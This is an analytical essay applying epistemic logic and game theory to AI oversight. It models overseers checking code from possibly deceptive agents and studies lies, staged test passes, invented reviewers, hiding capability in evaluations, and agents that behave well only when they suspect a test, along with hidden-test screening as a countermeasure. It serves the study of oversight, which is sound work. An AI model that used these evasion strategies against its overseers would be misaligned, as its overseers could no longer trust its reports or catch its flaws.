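The same limit applies when unreliable speakers choose their answers deliberately. Wildon (2014), in *Searching for knights and spies*, studies rooms of knights, who always tell the truth, and spies, including spies who lie or tell the truth as they see fit. He assumes that knights are a strict majority, because otherwise even asking every permitted question may leave everybody's identity uncertain. With such a majority, a strategy in *Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences* (2009) identifies everyone in a room of seven with at most nine questions.

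These theorems concern puzzles, and applying them to AI oversight requires a reason to think that most of the agents are honest. An overseer that questions seven copies of one AI system may not have such a reason. If the copies all follow the same rule, they are either all honest or all deceptive, so assuming that most are honest means assuming that the system is honest, which is what the overseer is trying to find out.

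### When evidence contradicts a believed lie

The trusting overseer in df believed the agent and now considers only hs and ds possible. It inspects the code, and the code fails. Neither world allows for this, so the update leaves the overseer with no possible worlds. Van Ditmarsch describes two other ways to handle information that contradicts a listener's beliefs. *Diversity of Agents and their Interaction* (Liu 2007) similarly allows the policy for revising beliefs to vary from one party to another.

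A sceptical listener rejects information that contradicts its beliefs. This protects an overseer that inspects first, because once it has found the flaw, it does not believe the agent's claim of "sound". But if the agent speaks first, a sceptical overseer with no earlier opinion accepts the lie. If it then treats the inspection result as another announcement, it rejects the result and keeps believing the agent.

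Even a lie that a sceptical listener rejects can carry information. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch uses, Anne and Bill each privately hear a number that is 0 or higher, and both know the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne lies, "I know your number." Bill knows that she has 2 or 4 and that she couldn't know his number in either case, so he doesn't believe her.

Bill can still ask why Anne said it. If she had 4, she would have known that Bill had 3 or 5 and would not believe her. If she had 2, she would have thought he might have 1, and with 1 he could have believed her and concluded that she had 0. So Bill has some reason to think she has 2. The argument is informal because it assumes that Anne would not bother with a lie she knew would fail.

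The third policy is to use plausibility rankings, which can cover events as well as worlds. For the wary overseer, Van Ditmarsch ranks truth as the most plausible event, then bluff, then lie. Suppose the overseer uses this ranking and knows that honest agents do not lie. After the agent says "sound", hs and ds are more plausible than df, so the overseer believes s without knowing it. If the code then fails inspection, only df remains, so the overseer knows that the code is flawed and that the agent lied. Its beliefs remain consistent throughout.

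This is the most useful of the three policies for an overseer, but it ranks events charitably. In van Ditmarsch's update, the ranking of events takes priority, and the overseer's earlier ranking of worlds only breaks ties. An overseer that thought the code was probably flawed would therefore believe it was sound as soon as the agent said so. Ranking lies first seems worse, because a deceptive agent with sound code could then make the overseer believe the code was flawed by telling the truth. If the overseer ranks all three events equally, its earlier opinion decides between the worlds that remain, which seems more sensible when it suspects the agent.

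None of these policies lets a listener's confidence change gradually. Van Ditmarsch's listeners either believe a statement completely or do not believe it, and the models do not count past lies. An overseer that has caught an agent lying ten times will still rank its next statement as truthful unless the modeller changes the ranking.

### Misleading without an obvious lie

Checking a log for false statements will not catch every attempt to mislead. In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016) study statements that are false when made but true afterwards. An example is "The code is sound, or you believe it is." Suppose the code is flawed and a trusting overseer has no opinion about it. The statement is false, but the overseer accepts it and comes to believe the code is sound, which makes the second half true. An auditor who later checks the statement will find it true, although the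 code is still flawed.

A lie can also come true by changing what people do. Ågotnes and colleagues describe two friends who are undecided about going to a party. Somebody falsely tells each that the other is going, so both go. An agent could do the same with two code reviewers by falsely telling each that the other has approved its code. If both then approve, the record will contain two approvals, and both of the agent's claims will have become true.

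Saying nothing can also mislead. Van Ditmarsch argues that when the protocol is common knowledge, a party can lie by failing to do what it requires, though some philosophers hold that an omission is never a lie. If the agent has to report every flaw it knows of, an honest agent stays silent only when it knows of none. When the agent knows whether its code is sound, its silence gives the overseer the same information as the word "sound" did, which is that the code is sound if the agent is honest.

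True statements may also mislead by what they leave out. A truth-teller in Liu and Wang's sense says nothing false, but it may choose which truths to tell. Suppose its code is flawed but passed every test, and the agent chose the tests. It may report that the code passed without mentioning that it chose the tests. An overseer that assumes tested code is sound will then wrongly conclude that this code is sound. The overseer should ask the agent whether the code is sound, because a truth-teller's answer has to be true.

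The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an event model in which a true message misleads people who never receive it. One party learns in private that p is true, while the others wrongly think that this party has just learned that p is false. In the code example, one overseer might receive a true report that the code is sound, while a second sees signs of a private message and assumes it is bad news. The second now believes that the code is flawed, that the first knows this, and that the first thinks nobody else has noticed the message. All three beliefs are false, although nobody has said anything untrue.

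The ordinary product update keeps the set of parties fixed, so it cannot represent an agent that invents a reviewer. *Changing agents and ascribing beliefs in dynamic epistemic logic* (Singh, Lodaya and Khemani, 2022) allows events to add parties for some listeners and not for others. In its example, from a children's story, a mouse scares off a fox by describing an invented monster, the gruffalo. After the update, the gruffalo exists in the worlds the fox considers possible but not in those the mouse considers possible. The fox also has beliefs about what the gruffalo believes. An overseer told about an invented reviewer might likewise reason about what that reviewer knew.

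Software can also plan deceptions of this kind. *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements* (Pham, Son and Pontelli) presents a planner that can include lies and misleading announcements in its plans, which earlier planners of this type could not. An overseer could use such a planner to look for ways an agent might deceive it.

An agent can deceive without using words. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) presents a logic of misdirection that separates what a party observes from what it believes. For example, somebody lost in thought at a window may see a car move without forming any belief about it. Actions can change either observations or beliefs. The paper also distinguishes simulation, which presents something false, from dissimulation, which hides something true.

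Their main example, a coin trick called the French Drop, uses both simulation and dissimulation. The magician pretends to pass a coin from the left hand to the right while keeping it hidden in the left. In their model, the spectators observe and believe that the coin is in the right hand. An agent that displays a faked test result is simulating, and one that conceals a failed test is dissimulating.

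Suppose the agent in the code example runs a test and shows the overseer a pass. The pass may be genuine, which requires the code to be sound, or staged, which we assume happens only if the code is flawed and the agent is deceptive. A trusting overseer takes every pass to be genuine, so it believes the code is sound even in df. A wary overseer cannot tell the two events apart, so hs, ds and df all remain possible, just as they did when the agent simply said "sound". To learn whether the code is sound, the overseer has to run a test that it knows the agent cannot fake.

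## Adding the agent's motives

The wary overseer in the code example cannot rule out df, where a deceptive agent calls flawed code sound. The overseer cannot rule it out even if the agent would lose far more from being caught than it could gain from the lie. The logic describes what an agent can say but not why it would say it. Game theory adds payoffs, which make some lies unprofitable, and probabilities, which let an overseer treat one possible world as more likely than another.

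### Probabilities for the four worlds

Suppose the overseer assigns probability 0.9 to the agent being honest and, independently, 0.8 to its code being sound. Multiplying these gives the probability of each world. As before, an honest agent says "sound" only when its code is sound, but a deceptive agent now always says "sound".

| World | Before | After "sound" | After "sound" and a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
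| hs | 0.72 | 0.878 | 0.9 |
| hf | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| ds | 0.08 | 0.098 | 0.1 |
| df | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0 |

When the overseer hears "sound", it rules out hf, the world where the agent is honest and the code is flawed. The other three worlds had a total probability of 0.82, so the overseer divides each by 0.82. The probability that the code is sound rises from 0.8 to 0.8/0.82, about 0.976. The probability that the agent is honest falls from 0.9 to 0.72/0.82, about 0.878, because deceptive agents always say "sound" and honest ones say it only four times in five.

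If the agent says "flawed" instead, the overseer concludes that it is honest. This inference is valid only if deceptive agents never admit a flaw, and some may start to once they learn that doing so earns trust.

The last column shows that if the code then passes an inspection that never errs, the probability of honesty returns to its initial 0.9. A hundred passes in a row would also leave it at 0.9 if deceptive agents write code as good as honest agents do. A clean record is evidence of honesty only if deceptive agents hand over flawed code more often than honest agents do. If half of deceptive agents' code were flawed, each pass would multiply the odds of honesty by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and ten passes would raise the probability from 0.9 to about 0.999. But that calculation holds only if the rate of flaws is fixed, and a deceptive agent may choose when to plant a flaw.

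### When planting a flaw does not pay

To look at that decision alone, leave accidental flaws aside, so that code is sound unless a deceptive agent plants a flaw in it. The agent gains 1 if nobody notices the flaw, loses 4 if the overseer catches it, and gets 0 if it plants nothing. The overseer inspects each program with probability q, and an inspection finds half of all flaws. The overseer therefore catches a planted flaw with probability q/2, and planting is worth

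(1 − q/2) × 1 − (q/2) × 4 = 1 − 2.5q.

This is negative when q is above 0.4. If the overseer inspects more than 40% of programs and the agent knows this, a deceptive agent that maximises its expected payoff will hand over sound code. The overseer can then rule out df for a program it has not inspected, an inference that the logic of the earlier sections could not support.

The conclusion depends on the assumed payoffs. If an unnoticed flaw were worth 5 to the agent, its expected payoff from planting one would be 5 − 4.5q, which is positive even when the overseer inspects everything. With the original payoffs, inspections that find fewer than one flaw in five cannot deter the agent, however often the overseer inspects. An overseer that is unsure what an AI system wants will usually be unsure of these payoffs too.

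Deterrence also makes it harder to learn about the agent. When q is above 0.4, honest and deceptive agents all hand over sound code, say "sound" and pass every inspection. Game theorists call this pooling, where different types behave alike and so their behaviour does not reveal their type. The table compares three inspection rates when one agent in ten is deceptive.

| Inspection rate | Value of planting | Flawed code gets through | Overseer catches a flaw | P(honest) after a passed inspection |
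|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 9% of programs | 1% of programs | 0.947 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 8.5% | 1.5% | 0.947 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | never | never | 0.9 |

An overseer that only wants sound code should inspect often, but one that wants to know whether the agent is deceptive has to inspect rarely enough to leave it some reason to misbehave. At an inspection rate of 0.3, that means running flawed code about one time in twelve. The conflict between these aims matters most if the overseer plans to give the agent work that nobody can inspect, because a perfect record under frequent inspection is no evidence about what the agent would do once inspections stop. The overseer might achieve both aims if the agent were wrong about when it is being inspected, which the next section discusses.

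### What each party expects of the other

So far the overseer has fixed its inspection rate in advance. Suppose instead that it decides each time whether to inspect, that inspecting lowers its payoff by 1, and that running flawed code lowers its payoff by 100. The table gives the deceptive agent's payoff first and the overseer's second. The overseer's payoffs are averages that account for the 90% chance that the agent is honest.

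| | Overseer inspects | Overseer skips |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent plants a flaw | −1.5, −6 | 1, −10 |
| Deceptive agent refrains | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the agent refrains, the overseer does better to skip the inspection. But if the overseer skips, the agent does better to plant a flaw. The overseer then does better to inspect, and if it inspects, the agent does better to refrain. In a Nash equilibrium, each party's strategy is a best reply to the other's. In the only equilibrium here, both parties choose at random, with the overseer inspecting with probability 0.4 and a deceptive agent planting a flaw with probability 0.2. The overseer loses 2 on average. If it could commit to inspecting at a rate just above 0.4, it would deter the agent and lose only about 0.4. The overseer therefore benefits from an inspection schedule that it cannot quietly abandon.

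An equilibrium does not explain how the parties come to expect the right things of each other. What the agent should do depends on what it expects the overseer to do, which depends on what the overseer expects of the agent, and so on. In a three-part paper of 1967–68, the economist John Harsanyi proposed handling this regress by giving each party a type, which covers all its private information, including its beliefs about the other parties' types (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015).

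For two parties, a type space consists of a set of types for each, T_A and T_O, and two functions:

λ_A : T_A → Δ(T_O × S_O)

λ_O : T_O → Δ(T_A × S_A)

Here S_A and S_O are the sets of strategies of the agent and the overseer, and Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions on X. Each type of agent has a probability for every combination of overseer type and overseer strategy. A finite table of such probabilities can encode an infinite hierarchy of beliefs: what the agent expects the overseer to do, what it thinks the overseer expects, and so on.

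The probabilities apply to combinations because a party needs them to judge whether the other is rational. Skipping an inspection makes sense for an overseer that expects sound code, but not for one that expects a flaw. Here is a type space for the inspection game, in which the agent's types describe it only if it is deceptive:

| Type | What it is certain of | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The overseer is O1 and skips | Plant |
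| O1 | The agent is A2 and refrains | Skip |
| A2 | The overseer is O2 and inspects | Refrain |
| O2 | The agent is A1 and plants | Inspect |

A party is rational if its choice maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. There is common belief in rationality if everyone assigns probability 1 to everyone being rational, to everyone believing this, and so on. If each type makes its best choice, both conditions hold throughout this type space. But if the actual types are A1 and O1, the agent plants a flaw and the overseer does not look. Rationality and common belief in rationality therefore do not rule out the lie, because the overseer can reason correctly from a false belief about the agent.

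Suppose we change the payoffs so that a regulator fines the overseer 2 for each inspection it skips. Skipping then has a payoff of −12 or −2, depending on what the agent does. Inspecting is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates skipping. An agent that believes the overseer is rational expects an inspection, so it refrains. An overseer that believes the agent reasons this way believes that the code is sound.

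This procedure is called iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies: delete every strategy that some other strategy strictly dominates, then look again at the smaller game, and repeat until nothing more goes. The strategies that survive are rationalizable, a notion that Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced separately in 1984. (With three or more parties this requires a condition given below.) The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the central theorem to Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) and Tan and Werlang (1988). It has two parts:

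- In any type space, if the parties are rational and there is common belief in rationality, they play strategies that survive the elimination.
- Every game has a type space in which the strategies consistent with these assumptions are exactly those that survive.

The theorem works because a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when no belief about the other parties would make it a best choice. To find out which lies the assumptions exclude, an overseer therefore needs the agent's payoffs and the elimination procedure, but doesn't have to guess what the agent believes. In the table without the fine, no strategy is dominated, so the procedure excludes no lies.

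Logicians can describe the elimination as a series of public announcements. *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (2007) takes up this link. Here the possible worlds are the four cells of the payoff table with the fine. Announcing "nobody plays a dominated strategy" deletes the two cells in which the overseer skips. Announcing it again deletes the remaining cell in which the agent plants. As in the puzzle of the children with dirty faces, the repeated announcement conveys something new because the first one removed some of the worlds.

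The second part of the theorem needs a type space with enough types. A small type space may exclude a strategy only because the modeller left out the beliefs that would justify it. Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) explain why such results require a rich type structure, usually one that contains all possible beliefs. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, extends the theorem to many games with infinitely many strategies, such as those where an overseer can pick any inspection rate between 0 and 1. The most general version relies on an extra axiom of set theory.

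Both parts also assume that no party thinks its choice affects what the others choose. This assumption may fail if the overseer is a copy of the agent, since the agent might expect the copy to decide as it does. A strictly dominated strategy can then be rational.

With several overseers, the agent may also think that their choices are linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which one of a player's options yields 2 if two other players' choices match and nothing otherwise. Each of the player's two alternatives yields 3 or nothing, depending on what one of those players chooses. If the player is sure the choices match and thinks each matching pair is equally likely, they expect 2 from the first option and 1.5 from either alternative. If they think the two players choose independently, they never have reason to prefer the first option. Before ruling out an agent's strategy, a modeller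 should therefore check that it would be a bad choice even if the agent thought its overseers shared an inspection schedule.

### Free words and hard evidence

The agent loses nothing by saying "sound", and the overseer cannot verify the claim from the message alone. Economists call such messages cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a speaker can convey this way when its interests differ somewhat from the listener's.

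In their best-known example, adapted to an overseer and an agent, the quality of the code is a number x, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, which only the agent knows. The overseer wants to grant a level of access equal to x, and the agent wants slightly more, x + b. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the level granted and the level it prefers. If the overseer took exact reports at face value, the agent would exaggerate by b, so the overseer cannot trust exact reports.

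The agent can still give a credible rough report. With b = 0.1, it can say whether x is above or below 0.3, and the overseer then grants 0.65 or 0.15, the middle of the corresponding range. An agent at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both levels, and agents on either side prefer the level meant for them. No finer division is stable at this b, and once b reaches 0.25 the agent cannot convey anything.

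A more extreme case is a deceptive agent that wants approval whatever the state of its code. An overseer that knew it was facing such an agent should ignore the word "sound". In the calculation above, the word raised the probability of sound code to 0.976 only because nine agents in ten are honest and would not call flawed code sound.

Evidence that the agent cannot fake works differently, even if the agent can withhold it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied sellers who can stay silent about the quality of their goods but cannot lie about it. Suppose scores on a test of code are spread evenly from 0 to 100, every agent can prove its score, and the overseer trusts each agent according to the score it expects that agent to have.

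If no agent showed its score, the overseer would expect 50, so every agent above 50 would do better to show its own. The overseer would then assume that a silent agent scored below 50, or 25 on average, so agents above 25 would show their scores too. This repeats until only an agent that scored 0 has no reason to show its score. The overseer can therefore treat silence as the worst possible score.

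The overseer can learn this much from silence only if it knows that the agent has a score, can show it freely and wants to look good. Suppose half of all agents never took the test. Agents with low scores can then stay silent and pass for agents with none. In equilibrium, agents scoring below about 41 stay silent, and the overseer should treat silence as a score of about 41. To make silence more informative, the overseer could require every agent to take the test and keep its own record that they did. The overseer also needs to know whether the agent wants to look strong or weak, because an agent that wants to look weak, perhaps to avoid restrictions, would hide high scores instead of low ones.

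A proof of soundness, like a passed inspection, would not reveal whether the agent is honest or deceptive, because either type would show the proof if its code were sound.

### Agreement between honest parties

Aumann's agreement theorem, by which two parties with the same starting probabilities cannot "agree to disagree", has a short proof. Suppose it is common knowledge that the overseer now gives s probability x and the agent gives it probability y. The set of all worlds reachable from the actual one along either party's links consists of whole cells of the overseer's partition. The overseer gives s probability x in each of these cells, so s has probability x over the whole set. The set also consists of whole cells of the agent's partition, so by the same reasoning s has probability y over the set, and x equals y.

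Parties can approach this state by taking turns announcing their current probabilities. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that they need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however many possible states of the world there are. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this approach to people and AI systems without assuming they start from the same probabilities.

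In Nayebi's framework, the parties try to agree on the expected value of some quantity for each task, such as how well an outcome suits the human. With one human, one AI system and one task that has D possible states, they reach approximate agreement after on the order of

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages. The first term is for finding common ground. As long as the parties disagree, their messages keep splitting cells of their partitions, until a single set of starting probabilities could account for everyone's current beliefs. Aaronson's method then takes over. For M tasks and N parties, the bound becomes MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

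D can be very large, since a task described by 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion states. Nayebi also proves that some problems need on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits under any protocol, so requiring agreement on very many tasks is bound to be slow. That lower bound does not contain D, so it leaves open whether a large number of states must slow the parties down.

These results concern human-AI alignment, but they do not cover an agent that lies, because they require each sender to send the message that the protocol prescribes for what it considers possible. The receiver knows this rule and the sender's initial partition, so it can delete every state in which the sender would have sent a different message. In df, a deceptive agent gives s probability 0 but announces 1. An overseer that expects honest reports also moves to 1, and the two appear to agree on something false. Aumann's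 theorem still holds, because the agent's real probability is not common knowledge. A wary overseer would stop at 0.976 while the agent continued to announce 1.

Nayebi does include a simple form of "obfuscated intent", which adds random noise to the messages. Unlike a liar, random noise does not push the overseer towards a chosen conclusion. Nayebi also warns that uncooperative parties may never reach agreement.

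Honest parties with the same goal can also agree too soon. Suppose the code is sound exactly when a setting on the overseer's machine matches a setting on the agent's. Each setting is equally likely to be on or off, and each party sees only its own. Both parties give probability 1/2 that the code is sound, so they agree at once and can announce 1/2 to each other forever. If either one revealed its setting, the other would know whether the code is sound.

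In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct games in which the parties immediately agree on the best action but earn a reward of at most 2^(−C/2), where C is the number of bits that the shortest good protocol needs and the largest possible reward is 1. With C = 10, the bound is about 0.03. An overseer should therefore ask the agent what it has observed as well as what it has concluded.

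### An agent that is wrong about the game

Most work with types assumes that everyone's beliefs come from one shared set of starting probabilities, called a common prior. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption and applies the resulting framework to an AI evaluation. A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what causes what and who observes what. In the paper's version, each party has its own diagram in mind, along with beliefs about the others' diagrams.

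The paper's example is a test of honesty that the agent mistakes for a test of dangerous capabilities. The agent has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. It reports its capability as high or low, and the overseer then decides whether to deploy it. The overseer can see the agent's real capability, so it can check the report. The agent gets a payoff of 1 if it is deployed and −1 if not. The overseer gets 1 for deploying an agent that reported truthfully, −5 for deploying one that did not, and 0 for not deploying.

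The agent believes that the overseer has no evidence except the report and wants to deploy weak systems but not strong ones. It mistakes its report for cheap talk, but the overseer can verify the report.

No common prior fits these beliefs. The agent gives the real game probability zero in both of the model's situations, so a common prior would have to do the same, but the overseer gives that game probability one.

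Foxabbott and colleagues prove that games of this kind have Nash equilibria under certain conditions, such as a finite number of possible games. They also argue that these equilibria can be unreasonable. The overseer's strategy has to include what it would do in the game that the agent imagines. The overseer is certain that it is not playing that game, so any behaviour there counts as a best reply, even choosing at random. But the agent thinks that game is real and has no reason to expect a rational overseer to act randomly in it.

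Their alternative limits how many levels of belief each party has and works up from the bottom:

1. The agent thinks that the overseer expects truthful reports. Such an overseer would deploy exactly those agents that report low capability.
2. The agent's best reply is to report low capability every time.
3. The overseer predicts this, looks at the agent's real capability and deploys it only if the report is true.

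A weak agent therefore tells the truth and is deployed, while a strong agent hides its capability and is not deployed. If the agent had understood the test, it would have told the truth and been deployed in either case. In this model, deception is a false report that the agent makes because it expects to benefit in the game it thinks it is playing. A true report of low capability is not a sign of honesty here, because an agent following the same strategy would have lied if it were strong.

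The example is hypothetical, and its outcome depends on the belief assumed in step 1. The overseer also has to be right about what the agent believes, which in practice may be as hard to establish as the agent's honesty.

Hypergames are a related approach in which each party has its own version of the game and may not know that some options exist. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player has never heard of scissors. An overseer that has not thought of a certain kind of attack is in the same position as that player. Hypergames usually use rankings of outcomes instead of numerical values, which suits an overseer that can guess which outcomes an agent prefers but not by how much.

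### Beliefs that a model must leave out

A modeller who worries about leaving out an important belief might try to include them all. This is possible in one sense for beliefs expressed as probabilities, because Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space in 1985 that contains every other type space. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the epistemic models of the earlier sections have no universal version, with some qualifications about the language used to describe them.

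Another way to ask for completeness is to require that each party could hold any belief about the other that the modeller can describe. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, prove that this is impossible. Their argument uses the notion of an assumption, meaning a party's strongest belief, from which all its other beliefs follow. With an agent and an overseer in place of their Ann and Bob, the problem comes from this sentence:

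The agent believes that the overseer assumes that the agent believes that the overseer's assumption is wrong.

Let C be the last part, "the agent believes that the overseer's assumption is wrong". The whole sentence then becomes "the agent believes that the overseer assumes C". Is C true?

- Suppose C is true. The agent knows its own beliefs, so it believes C. It also believes that C is what the overseer assumes, so it believes the overseer's assumption is right. That makes C false.
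- Suppose C is false. The agent knows that it lacks the belief that C describes, so it believes that C is false. It also believes that C is what the overseer assumes, so it believes the overseer's assumption is wrong. That makes C true.

No combination of beliefs can make the sentence true, although each part of it makes sense. The formal theorem concerns first-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", applied to the parties' types and beliefs. In any such model, some set of one party's types can be described in that language even though no type of the other party assumes it. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that if the players have the analyst's tools, they can think about some statements that they cannot assume.

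This is compatible with the universal type space, which includes all consistent hierarchies of probabilities but need not include a type for every describable set. Using a weaker language also avoids the problem. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) reports that Brandenburger and Keisler built a model that is complete for statements without negation. Such statements cannot express that an assumption is wrong. The paper also extends the impossibility argument to more than two parties.

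Despite the theorem, an overseer can prove that no rational agent in a given type space would plant a flaw, because that calculation does not need a complete model. But if the overseer describes beliefs in a language as rich as first-order logic, it cannot also claim that the type space covers everything an agent might assume about the overseer. The theorem does not identify any particular deception that an overseer would miss.

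## What the agent believes about being checked

Frequent inspections deter a deceptive agent only if it expects them. Many checks on AI systems are tests that use made-up tasks whose output nobody will use. A deceptive agent that recognises a test gains nothing by planting a flaw in it, so it can write sound code there and plant flaws only in real work.

### When a test bears on real use

Suppose the agent writes code once in a test and once for real use. It could follow any of four rules, but two of them require it to know which situation it is in.

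| Code in the test | Code in real use | If the agent can tell them apart | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | possible | possible |
| sound | flawed | possible | impossible |
| flawed | sound | possible | impossible |
| flawed | flawed | possible | possible |

If the agent can tell them apart, sound code in the test leaves the first two rows, and the overseer has learned nothing about real use. If the agent cannot, only the first row is left. (An agent may also choose at random, which is why one test is rarely enough.)

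This follows from the definition of a protocol, by which a party's actions depend only on its local state. Test results limit what the agent can do in real use if the following is true at every point of real use:

¬K_A ¬test

The condition is that the agent never knows its work is real, because some test would have put it in exactly the same local state. If it does know that a task is real, its good conduct in tests does not rule out any conduct on that task. The agent may recognise some tests as tests, provided that every real task could be a test as far as it knows. Its local state includes its memory, so an agent that remembers 20 tests and knows that there are only 20 also knows that the next task is real.

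The overseer has to know that the condition holds. If it cannot rule out that the agent can spot real work, it cannot rule out the second row either.

### Hiding which task is real

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out what an overseer gains by hiding which task is real. Their agent is either aligned with the overseer or misaligned, and the overseer gives probability π to its being misaligned. In terms of the code example, the game runs as follows:

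1. The overseer chooses a number of tests, N, and a rule for deploying the agent based on the results.
2. The agent learns its own type.
3. In each test the agent hands over sound or flawed code, and the overseer can tell which.
4. The overseer applies its rule.
5. If the overseer deploys the agent, the agent faces the same choice once more, for real.

Only the last step affects the payoffs directly, and the overseer has no way to punish the agent except by not deploying it.

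| | Not deployed | Deployed, sound code | Deployed, flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 0 | G | −1 |
| Aligned agent | 0 | G | −1 |
| Misaligned agent | 0 | −1 | R |

If the agent knows when it is being tested, both types pass every test and then do what they like on the real task, so the tests are worthless. Chen and colleagues therefore put all N tests and the real task into one information set, a group of positions in a game that a player cannot tell apart. To do this, the overseer makes the tasks look alike and erases the agent's memory between them, or runs identical copies of the agent. The agent knows the rules of the game but not its position in it, so it can only choose a single probability p of handing over sound code, which applies to every task.

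Suppose the overseer deploys the agent only if it passes every test. The misaligned agent's expected payoff is

p^N × [(1 − p)R − p].

The first factor is its chance of passing all the tests and the second is what it expects from the real task. If it always plants flaws, the overseer never deploys it and it gets 0. If it never plants one, it gets −1. The best choice lies in between, at

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

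Take R = 4 and suppose that one agent in ten is misaligned.

| Tests | Misaligned agent's chance of sound code, per task | Its chance of passing every test | P(aligned) after it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.957 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 17% | 0.982 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 5% | 0.994 |
| 19 | 0.76 | 0.5% | 0.999 |

More tests make the misaligned agent more careful, but p never reaches R/(R + 1), here 0.8, because above that level the agent would rather not be deployed. Every test therefore has at least a one in five chance of exposing it, and enough tests almost certainly will. Chen and colleagues call this screening. Passing many tests is evidence of alignment here, unlike the hundred passed inspections in the earlier example, because a misaligned agent cannot keep its flaws for the real task.

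Testing also partly disciplines a misaligned agent that passes, since the agent writes sound code with the same probability p in real use. Whether that makes it worth deploying depends on G. The overseer breaks even when the chance of sound code is 1/(G + 1). If flawed code does ten times as much harm as sound code does good, G is 0.1 and the overseer needs a chance of about 0.91. This agent will never choose a p that high, so the overseer should aim to screen it out. If G is 1, the overseer needs only 0.5. It can then run many tests and deploy any agent that meets a pass mark slightly under 80% sound code. The misaligned agent responds by doing just well enough to pass, and deploying it is worth about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the overseer. In general, discipline can beat screening when R is greater than 1/G.

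The overseer gets this benefit only if it commits to acting on the test results. If it would gain by deploying a misaligned agent anyway, it is tempted to ignore the results, and an agent that foresees this will stop behaving well. Screening still works without commitment, as long as the agent's memory is erased.

An overseer that cannot erase the agent's memory could randomise the number of tests. If it picks a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, and deploys only after a perfect record, a misaligned agent does best to plant a flaw in its first task, which is a test 99 times in 100. But when the draw is 0, the overseer must deploy an agent it has never tested. An overseer that distrusted the agent would not do this without a binding commitment. Chen and colleagues prove that, without one, an overseer that tests an agent with intact memory does no better than if it decided on its initial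 probabilities alone.

The payoff of −1 for sound code also affects what the overseer can learn. Chen and colleagues describe it as the worst case, because the misaligned agent would rather not be deployed than do good work, but it helps an overseer that wants to identify the agent's type. If the misaligned agent instead gets 1 for sound code in real use, with R still 4, three hidden tests are enough to make it hand over sound code every time. The overseer then learns nothing about the agent's type, because the types are pooling again.

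### An agent that gets hints

Making a test look exactly like real work is hard, so Chen and colleagues also let the agent receive signals about where it is in the game. They prove that screening still works with enough tests if every signal the agent might receive also appears in tests with at least some fixed positive probability, however small. This matches the one-sided condition above. Screening can fail if the agent can be sure that some real work is not a test, but an obvious test only wastes effort and does not undermine the others.

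How often an overseer can tolerate the agent knowing that its task is real depends on R. Suppose R is 4, and the agent sometimes gets proof that its task is real and otherwise cannot be sure. If it gets proof in a fifth of real tasks, it can plant flaws only in those, behave perfectly whenever it is unsure, and break even on deployment, since 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. If it gets proof in more than a fifth, it can pass every test and still come out ahead. The general limit is 1/(R + 1), so if a flaw is worth enough to the agent, it needs proof in very few real tasks.

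Unreliable hints are less damaging, but they force the overseer to run more tests. If the agent gets a hint before each task and the hints are right nine times in ten, the formula in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* gives a misaligned agent with R = 4 about a 4% chance of passing 100 tests. Without hints, it would have the same chance of passing ten.

The scheme also assumes that the overseer can simulate the real task and judge every test result correctly, which limits where it applies. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mathematical proof would be easy to judge, but that valuable work requiring long-term planning may be hard to simulate and to judge.

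### An agent that misjudges the risk

The misaligned agent in that game understands the rules perfectly. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study agents that misunderstand their situation and cannot correct the mistake by learning. They borrow the concept of Berk-Nash rationalizability from the economists Esponda and Pouzo.

The agent starts with a set of possible descriptions of its environment, which may not include the true one. It comes to believe whichever descriptions best fit the data it sees, which depends on its own actions. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if taking it produces data that supports beliefs under which the action is best. The rationalizable actions are those that survive repeated elimination. In each round, the modeller deletes every action that is not best under any belief the agent could have learned from the actions still left. Ordinary rationalizability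 does not require that a party could have learned its beliefs from experience.

Xu and colleagues apply this to an agent that can be honest, for a payoff of V_H, or deceive, for V_S if it succeeds and V_F if the overseer catches it. Deception looks worthwhile when the agent believes that its chance of being caught is below a critical rate:

(V_S − V_H)/(V_S − V_F)

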